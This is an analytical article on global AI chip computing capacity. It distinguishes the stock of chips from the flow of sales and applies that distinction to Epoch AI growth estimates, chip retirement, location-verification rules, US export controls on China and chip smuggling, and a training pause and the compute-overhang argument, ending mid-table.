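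A training run's size is measured in total operations, not operations per second. In a summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run with a known figure, though Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. An H100 that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, would need roughly 40,000 years to do that much work, so 160,000 of them would need three months. The whole run equals 0.2 percent of the work 20 million such chips could do in a year.

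Training runs have also grown faster than the stock, by about five times a year since 2020. This was possible because developers ran them on more chips or for longer, and because the leading developers acquired chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If two companies together started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would be using about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the total.

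### What the published growth rates measure

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It calculated this rate by fitting an exponential trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The 3.3 is the growth rate of sales, a flow, but Epoch AI presented it as the growth rate of total capacity, a stock.

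The October 2026 figure, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also describes quarterly sales, which had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This time, a careful reader can tell from the word "new" in the title. Li's November article, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the total computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year.

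| Published | Described as | Growth calculated from | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Total capacity | Quarterly sales since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| October 2026 | New capacity | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| November 2026 | Total capacity | All chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |

Most of the difference between the January and October figures comes from the choice of period. The January trend includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Adding up Epoch AI's table gives 91,000 H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, nearly six times as many. Sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded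 no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023. Because a stock's growth rate lags behind that of its inflow, the world's stock of computing power was still growing faster than sales in 2025. The stock tripled that year, while the amount of compute added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. By the autumn of 2026 the two rates had nearly met, with the stock growing 2.6-fold a year and the inflow 2.5-fold.

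The January estimate's 90 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1, excludes both of the later figures. However, the interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of a steady sales trend. It doesn't account for a change in the trend or for the difference between sales and the total. The estimate may also be too high because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect, saying that these makers accounted for less than 10 percent of production in early 2024. In its own table, however, they account for about 25 percent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year.

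Other publications have repeated the January figure as a fact about the stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in global AI compute capacity at 3.3-fold a year and the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a stock of 20 million would grow to 66 million in one year, compared with 52 million at 2.6-fold.

Errors of this kind grow with the length of a projection. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) projected the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, out to 2032, assuming that compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Over six years, that rate produces five times as much compute as growth of 2.6-fold a year. The projected token supply may still be too low. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on a measure that also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between them.

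### What happens when sales stop growing

Suppose that sales have doubled every nine months for a long time and that no chip ever leaves service. Sales then grow by a factor of 2^(12/9), or 2.52, each year. The equivalent continuous growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 0.75, or 0.924 a year. If S is the current rate of sales per year, chips of age a were sold at a rate of S × e^(−0.924a), and adding up all ages gives

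stock = ∫ S e^(−0.924a) da = S ÷ 0.924 ≈ 1.08 S

with a running from zero to infinity. The stock is worth about 1.08 years of current sales. If sales now stay flat, the next year adds S to a stock of 1.08 S, an increase of 92 percent. If sales halve overnight, the stock still grows by 46 percent.

| Sales from now on | Stock today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
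| Keep doubling every nine months | 100 | 252 | 635 | 1,600 |
| Stay flat | 100 | 192 | 285 | 377 |
| Halve, then stay flat | 100 | 146 | 192 | 239 |

This has the same structure as the department store problem that most of the MIT students got wrong, in which arrivals level off well above departures. After three years of flat sales, the stock is less than a quarter of what it would have been had sales kept growing, but nearly four times what it was when growth stopped. A policy that promised to hold computing power at that earlier level would have failed.

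Growth under "flat" sales also depends on which period's sales are held constant. The 92 percent assumes that sales stay at today's rate. If each of the next four quarters matches the quarter just ended, the stock grows by 83 percent, and if the next twelve months match the last twelve, it grows by 60 percent. Epoch AI's rounded figures give a result close to the 83 percent. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and four more quarters like it would have added 80 percent.

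Even when spending is flat, sales of computing power grow, because a dollar buys more of it each year. Epoch AI estimates this improvement at about 30 percent a year. At that rate, with constant budgets, the stock in the example grows by 106 percent in the first year. Installed compute can therefore double in the year after investment in AI chips levels off.

### How chips leave the stock

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because it expects them to make little difference while sales are growing so fast. Its data support this. The chips it recorded for 2022 amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, and those for 2022 and 2023 together amount to 8 percent. If owners had scrapped every recorded chip more than two years old, the total would still have been above 18 million.

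Nobody knows exactly how long the chips last. Epoch AI says several years, calls the exact figure controversial, and thinks that many chips from 2023 and earlier are still in service. In their 2025 accounts, the largest cloud companies spread the cost of servers over roughly five to six years, but this is a financial assumption, not a measurement of when they switch the servers off. Rental contracts also keep chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long terms, so chips remain in its fleet for several years.

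Chip lifetimes start to matter once sales level off. If sales in the nine-month example are frozen and every chip lasts exactly three years, the stock rises until it equals three years of sales, about three times its size at the freeze. If every chip lasts five years, the stock rises to 4.7 times its size at the freeze. The totals under these two assumptions differ by only about 5 percent on the day of the freeze, but by 67 percent five years later. An estimate of chip life that is good enough for calculating today's total may therefore be far too rough for a forecast.

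Chips of every age break down, so fast growth does not hide breakdowns quite as well. If 5 percent of all chips failed permanently each year, the stock in the example would be about 5 percent smaller than cumulative sales suggest.

Obsolescence depends on prices. An owner switches off a working chip when it earns less than its power and space cost, or when a better chip could use that power and space. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which gave owners a reason to keep old ones running. People can easily mistake a falling share of total computing power for obsolescence. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because newer chips outnumber and outperform them, and it would fall even if every old chip kept working.

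A shortage of electricity can force owners to remove chips earlier. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia's A100 draws up to 400 watts and counts as 0.32 of an H100, while the newer B300 draws up to 1,400 watts and counts as 2.5. That is 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt for the A100 and 1.8 for the B300. When a data centre with no spare power replaces A100s with B300s, more than two-fifths of the new computing power only replaces what was removed, so sales overstate the centre's growth. If the owner sells the old chips to someone with spare power, they still count towards the world's stock. New chips can also sit in storage until a site has power for them, which lengthens the delay between sale and use.

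### Rules that apply only to new chips

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require it on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

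How quickly such a rule covers most computing power depends on how old the chips are. If sales have doubled every nine months, 60 percent of all computing power is less than a year old, 24 percent is between one and two years old, and 16 percent is older. If that growth continues, a rule for new chips would cover 60 percent of computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. The real stock at the end of 2025 was younger than in this example, since it had tripled in a year. The table compares this example with the case where sales stop growing, again assuming that no chips retire.

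| Time since the rule began | Sales keep doubling every nine months | Sales flat from the day the rule began | Sales already flat for three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| 2 years | 84% | 65% | 33% |
| 3 years | 94% | 73% | 42% |

A rule that seems to work quickly during a boom would therefore work slowly in a mature market. The retirement of old chips helps in that case, because if no chip lasts longer than five years, then after five years the rule covers every chip in use. The figures apply to exported chips only if exports grow at the same pace as global sales.

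A rule can also cover a high percentage of chips and still leave many outside it. During a boom, the covered share rises because so many new chips arrive, while the old ones keep working. Suppose a rule had applied to every chip sold anywhere after the end of 2025. With sales still doubling every nine months, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would make up only 6 percent of the total by the end of 2028. If they all still worked, they could in principle carry out 500 training runs the size of Grok 4's each year. Coverage of 94 percent is excellent for a government that wants to know where most of the world's compute is, but a government that wants to prevent a single secret training run has to consider how many chips are outside the rule.

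The 180-day delay between enactment and the start of the requirement adds to that number. If the stock doubles every nine months, it grows by nearly 60 percent during the delay, and all of that growth is exempt. Applying the rule to existing chips would avoid both problems, and is feasible if a software update is enough. Coverage would then depend on how many owners install the update rather than how many new chips they buy.

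### Registers of who holds which chips

In 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, raised the question of stock and flow accounting for chips. A register would put this into practice. If a company had 1,000 chips, bought 200, sold 50 and scrapped 30, it should have 1,120. If an inspector counts only 1,090, 30 chips are unaccounted for. The Chip Security Act as introduced would let the commerce secretary keep such a register for exported chips, with the location and current user of each.

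A diversion of enough chips for a training run like Grok 4's could go unnoticed in public sales estimates. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200s runs from about 676,000 to 930,000 chips. That interval is about 254,000 chips wide, which is more than the 160,000 that could carry out such a run in three months.

A register needs an opening count of existing chips. If it starts empty and records only new sales, its coverage grows at the rates in the table above. Asking existing owners to declare their chips is much faster because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Declarations from these five companies would immediately give a register as much coverage as it would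 get from recording new sales for 16 months during the boom, or for more than two and a half years if sales were flat. The other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many more owners, including any who bought smuggled chips and so have a strong reason not to declare them.

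## Judging export controls while stockpiles last

When a strong Chinese model comes out, critics of US controls on chip sales to China often overlook that its developer may have trained it on chips bought before the controls took effect. Defenders sometimes make the opposite mistake and blame those older chips for every apparent failure of the controls.

### What the critics' argument needs

The critics usually argue in a single step: Chinese models keep improving, so chip controls have failed. That step depends on four premises.

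| Premise | It fails if |
|---|---|
| The United States wanted to stop Chinese models from improving at all | It wanted to slow them down or stay ahead |
| The controls had already reduced the number of chips the developer could use | The developer trained on chips it bought earlier |
| The controls covered the way the developer got its chips | The developer bought a chip that was still legal, or rented chips abroad |
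| Models stop improving without more chips | Better training methods get more out of the same chips |

The best-known test case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025 and convinced many commentators that the controls had failed. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023, 14 months before V3 came out.

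V3 is therefore weak evidence against the 2023 ban, which could not take away H800s that DeepSeek already had. It is better evidence against the 2022 rules. For most of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip almost as good for training as the one they could no longer get, a flaw in the rules that waiting longer would not have corrected.

Training V3 also took little computing power, about 3×10²⁴ operations, which is less than 1 percent of Grok 4's total. A country can lose most of its chip imports and still manage a training run of that size. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

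### Telling a lag from a failure

A defender of the controls can respond to each new Chinese model by pointing out that the old chips still work. That was a fair answer for DeepSeek-V3, but if defenders give the same answer for every model, nothing could count against the policy. Anyone who argues that the controls take effect with a lag should say what the old stock can still be used to train or run, and when it will stop being enough.

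Ten thousand H800s running for three months could perform roughly 3×10²⁵ operations, ten times what V3 needed but a sixteenth of what Grok 4 needed. A company with those chips and nothing newer could keep training models of V3's size for years, but to train one the size of Grok 4 it would need more chips. Because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, a stockpile of old chips becomes insufficient for the largest models long before it becomes insufficient for small ones.

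The type of chip also helps, because it shows roughly when a Chinese buyer could have got it legally.

| Nvidia chip | When Chinese companies could buy it legally |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | In 2023, until October |
| H20 | From 2024 to April 2025; the US relented in July 2025, but China then restricted imports |
| H200 | Since December 2025, with a US licence |
| B200 and other advanced Blackwell chips | Never |

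China legally stocked up on H800s before export controls covered them, so an H800 at work there in 2026 is a sign that the controls take time to have their full effect. A B200 at work there is a sign that chips are getting past the controls, because China never had a legal stock of B200s.

Prices can also help show whether export controls are limiting China's chip supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get enough chips another way. If the premium disappeared while demand stayed strong, that would suggest that smugglers or Chinese manufacturers were meeting the demand.

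Developers' choices are harder to interpret. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips made by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek may have tried Ascend because it was short of Nvidia chips, or because of political pressure to use Chinese ones.

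### How chips have reached China

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's smuggling study. That was only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because an H20 calculates at about 15 percent of an H100's speed. But the H20 has more memory than an H100, so this figure understates how useful the chips are for running trained models.

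Buyers hurried to order H20s before the licence requirement, partly because they feared a ban and partly because of demand for DeepSeek's models. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in its quarter ending that April. Anyone who counted the orders as chips already in China would have greatly overestimated the stock.

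Huawei stockpiled parts instead of finished chips. Its main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls, and China acquired 13 million HBM stacks. The dies were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million.

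In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year. They predicted that, without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 they estimated for 2025. This was the kind of dated forecast that a claim about a lag needs, and it seems to have been wrong about the number of chips. Epoch AI's study of Huawei estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026:

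| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Remaining stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had considered the slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used it anyway, in a chip meant for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed. HBM was scarce, as Patel and colleagues said, but Huawei found a partial way around the shortage.

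The next test comes in 2027, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM alone would let Huawei produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than the 880,000 Epoch expects from all sources in 2026. If production rises far above that level once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will have found other memory, or Chinese factories will have expanded faster than expected.

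Even with the higher production, Huawei supplies far less computing power than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it described as double the highest public estimates, and two million in 2026. The 2025 assumption matched later estimates. With these assumptions, the think tank calculated that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is slightly lower.

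Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers in China. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first estimate, Epoch assumed that the authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling.

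The known cases are uncertain too. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which 111,000 come from one company, Megaspeed of Singapore. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 chips in a late-2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the total for known cases falls by about two-fifths. Epoch AI's model partly allows for this by treating each allegation as uncertain.

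Trade records give independent evidence that smuggling is large. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including some that universities acquired. The flow seems to have continued, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, although the customs category also includes ordinary servers. Judged by chip type, much of this is a leak, because Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of what smugglers brought in during 2025.

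Legal sales of the H200 have added far less. In July 2026, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Their US licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips must stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November.

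The US can therefore grant many licences while few chips are delivered. The low deliveries don't show that US controls are working, because Beijing also decides how many H200s may enter China.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. ByteDance trained its Seed models on a US cloud service in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

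A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
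- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for companies with US headquarters.

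An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many H800s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. The threshold blocks much larger runs if a company cannot rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

Rented computing power can disappear much faster than a stock of imported chips. A company that loses access to a rented data centre keeps any models it has trained but none of the chips. The 90-day provision, however, puts only a data centre's future chips at risk, not the ones it already has. An operator therefore has a strong reason to comply if it plans to expand, but much less reason if it already has all the chips it wants.

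### China's share of the world's computing power

Published comparisons of Chinese and American computing power count different things. The comparisons in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, and from IFP, a Washington think tank.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| China owns just over 5% of the world total (Epoch AI, chip owners) | Chips that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented ones |
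| About 10% has ended up in China (Epoch AI, chip imports) | Chips since 2022, estimated from customs records and Chinese production |
| The US has 6 times as much in 2027 (Rhodium Group) | Chips installed in the US, compared with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including rented chips |
| The US obtains 31 times as much in 2026 (IFP) | New chips only, if the US bans all exports to China and nobody smuggles any |

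Smuggling could account for most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. If China has just over 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 1.1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises that to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent, and the low and high ends of Epoch's range give 7 and 14 percent. The world total doesn't change, because it already counts the smuggled chips as sales to other buyers.

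The 31-to-1 ratio compares flows in a hypothetical year, so it is consistent with a much smaller ratio between stocks. The ratio between stocks would approach 31 to 1 only if such years continued until new chips far outweighed existing ones.

China's stock can also grow quickly while its share of the world total falls. Suppose that in 2026 China adds the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei, 40,000 from H200s and 480,000 from smuggling, the same as the estimate for 2025. If the world total grows 2.6-fold, its recent rate, the result is as follows.

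| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.76 million | 1.40 million | 3.16 million |
| World | 20 million | 32 million | 52 million |
| China's share | 8.8% | 4.4% | 6.1% |

This leaves out rented chips and Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. In this example, China's computing power grows by 80 percent in a year while its share of the world total falls by almost a third, so critics of the controls could cite the first figure and defenders the second. To keep its share, China would have to add about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as it does here.

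The size of China's stock matters more for whether it can do something at all. If Chinese companies could pool 3.16 million H100-equivalents, they could carry out about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Whether they can keep up with American developers, whose own stock is growing, depends more on China's share.

Neither number measures how much the controls achieved. China's share would also fall if American companies spent more on chips. Measuring a control's effect requires comparing China's stock with what it would have been without the control. IFP attempts this for a proposed sale of B30As, cut-down Blackwell chips. It estimates that allowing the sale would reduce the American advantage in new computing power in 2026 from 31-fold to less than fourfold. The estimate covers how much one decision could affect a year's purchases, and the 31-fold figure assumes no smuggling.

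### Buying ahead of a ban

If buyers know that a ban is coming, they can stock up. Suppose a company that buys 100 chips a month learns that a ban will take effect in three months, and triples its purchases until then.

| Chips bought since the start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Ban without warning | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
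| Ban with three months' warning | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Until month 9, the company that had warning of the ban owns more chips than it would have without the ban. Sales fall from 300 a month to zero when the ban begins, which looks like an immediate success. A fair evaluation would start before the announcement and count the early purchases against the policy.

Something similar happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million China acquired. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. The press had also discussed the controls for months before the announcement. Japan and the Netherlands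 often follow US controls on chipmaking equipment about six months later, if at all, and Chinese companies use the interval to order years' worth of tools.

Experiments suggest that people over-order even without a good reason. In the beer distribution game, four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each player decides every week how much to order from the next, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Players pay for every case they hold and twice as much for every case they owe their customers. The retailer's customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onward.

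Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) analysed 11 teams playing the beer game. Customer demand rose by only four cases a week, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32. The teams' costs averaged $2,028, ten times the $204 that a good ordering rule would have achieved. Players gave too little weight to orders already on their way, only about a third of what they gave to beer in stock.

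In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (2015), Sterman and Gökhan Dogan studied a version of the game in which customer demand never changed and every player knew it. The factory had unlimited capacity, and nobody competed for supplies, so hoarding was never rational. Even so, 22 percent of participants placed orders more than 25 times as large as demand.

These experiments are more useful as a warning about order data than as an explanation of why Chinese buyers stocked up, since the threat of a ban gave them a good reason to. When people fear a shortage, they can order far more than they need or will ever receive, so a government that sees a surge in orders should wait for delivery figures before estimating the stockpile.

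Short notice reduces stockpiling but is harder on companies that have already paid for goods. The remote-access rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, with a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already on their way.

### Limits on totals and limits on sales

A limit on annual sales is easy to mistake for a limit on the stock. A country allowed to buy 20,000 chips a year can exceed 50,000 in the third year and keep buying, although its limit looks stricter than a total cap of 50,000.

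The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set limits on totals. Apart from 18 close allies and countries under an arms embargo, such as China, most countries were each to receive up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An agreement with the US government could double that amount. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the limit, so a country's total could exceed it. The rule also limited a share of the stock directly, by requiring some large US cloud companies to keep no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

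A fixed allocation becomes tighter as the world's computing power grows. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents was about 0.75 percent of that power at the end of 2024 and 0.25 percent a year later. The allocations never took effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

The H200 policy of January 2026 limits sales instead. It allows case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as Forkast reports. Sales to China may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to US customers, according to the online guide *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026). Exporters must also show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

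| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | H200 policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Most countries other than close allies and those under arms embargo | China and Macau |
| Limit | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | Half of the volume shipped to US customers |
| Effect of more US purchases | None | Raises the limit |
| Largest possible stock | Roughly fixed until 2028, apart from small orders | No fixed maximum |

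The H200 limit keeps China's purchases of that chip below America's, but does not cap the number China may eventually own. A ratio can work if the policy is meant only to preserve a lead, but keeping a country below a certain amount of computing power requires a limit on the total and some way to count the chips already there.

### Do controls encourage Chinese chipmaking?

A common objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as US controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to them. Each new user also helps Huawei improve its software, which attracts more users. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI considers this loop plausible but says it has barely started.

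Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and will continue whatever the United States sells. China's restrictions on importing H20s and H200s, imposed after the United States allowed their sale, partly support this. Patel and colleagues also argue that a shortage of memory, not of customers, limits Chinese chip production. If so, controls on memory and chipmaking equipment would slow domestic production even if controls on finished chips encouraged it.

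Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 compare computing power installed in the United States with what is available to Chinese firms.

| US advantage in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Chinese chipmaking expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the controls don't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking expands, tighter ones leave the United States further ahead whether that expansion is fast or slow. But if tighter controls make it expand quickly, and it would otherwise expand slowly, the US lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and tightening no longer gives an advantage. The lead in 2027 would still be larger under tighter controls, at 12 times compared with 7. How much that temporary advantage is worth depends on what the United States could do with it.

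### Do better methods make up for fewer chips?

Another objection is that Chinese developers can make up for missing chips by using the chips they have more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose stock of chips never grew could, after two years, match the performance of an earlier training run that used eight times as much computing power. One should therefore expect better Chinese models even if a control has cut off every new chip.

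American developers can use better methods too, especially when Chinese companies publish theirs, so efficiency does not by itself close the gap. If both sides had the same methods and put the same share of their chips into a training run, a country with a sixth of the computing power would reach a given level of performance about 21 months later. With a twelfth, the delay would be 29 months, so doubling the gap adds eight months. In practice the delay could be shorter, because a country can concentrate its chips in a few companies and train its models on the outputs of better models.

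The strength of the objection depends on the purpose of the control. If the United States wants to stay ahead, methods that both sides share do not affect its lead. If it wants to keep China from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability, that capability takes fewer chips to reach every year, so a limit that is tight enough today will eventually be too loose.

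## Pausing training while chip production continues

A pause on large training runs forbids one use of chips while factories keep making more, whereas an export control cuts off new chips but doesn't restrict how buyers use the ones they already own. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help plan a slowdown. According to IFP, their letter called for the capacity to "pace" AI research through international coordination.

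A common objection is that a pause would backfire by creating a compute overhang, which is computing power that nobody is using for the largest training runs it would allow. Chips would accumulate and methods would improve during the pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

### How the overhang argument developed

People first used the idea of hardware overhang as a reason to hurry. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how some people who worried about AI argued over the past decade for developing it as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed most of the world's hardware, no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman used the argument in 2023. The website calls this an excuse because Altman then rushed to build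 far more hardware, but his inconsistency does not make the argument wrong.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the overhang argument as it applies to pauses. It imagines a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with much more computing power, and capabilities rise very fast until they return to their old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring the overhang by how much leading developers could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and were allowed to.

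*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that some people conclude from continued chip production that a pause helps less than it seems, while others conclude that it does more harm than good. The first claim follows from arithmetic if developers catch up quickly. The claim of net harm also needs a reason to think that a sudden jump is dangerous enough to outweigh the time gained.

### A one-year pause in numbers

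Suppose installed compute grows at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, and developers carry out a new largest training run every six months, always using the same share of the stock. A one-year pause begins just after one of these runs. For simplicity, each run takes no time.

| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 100 | 161 | 260 | 419 | 676 |
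| Largest run so far, no pause | 100 | 161 | 260 | 419 | 676 |
| Largest run so far, pause and full catch-up | 100 | 100 | 260 | 419 | 676 |
| Largest run so far, pause and then the old growth rate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 161 | 260 |

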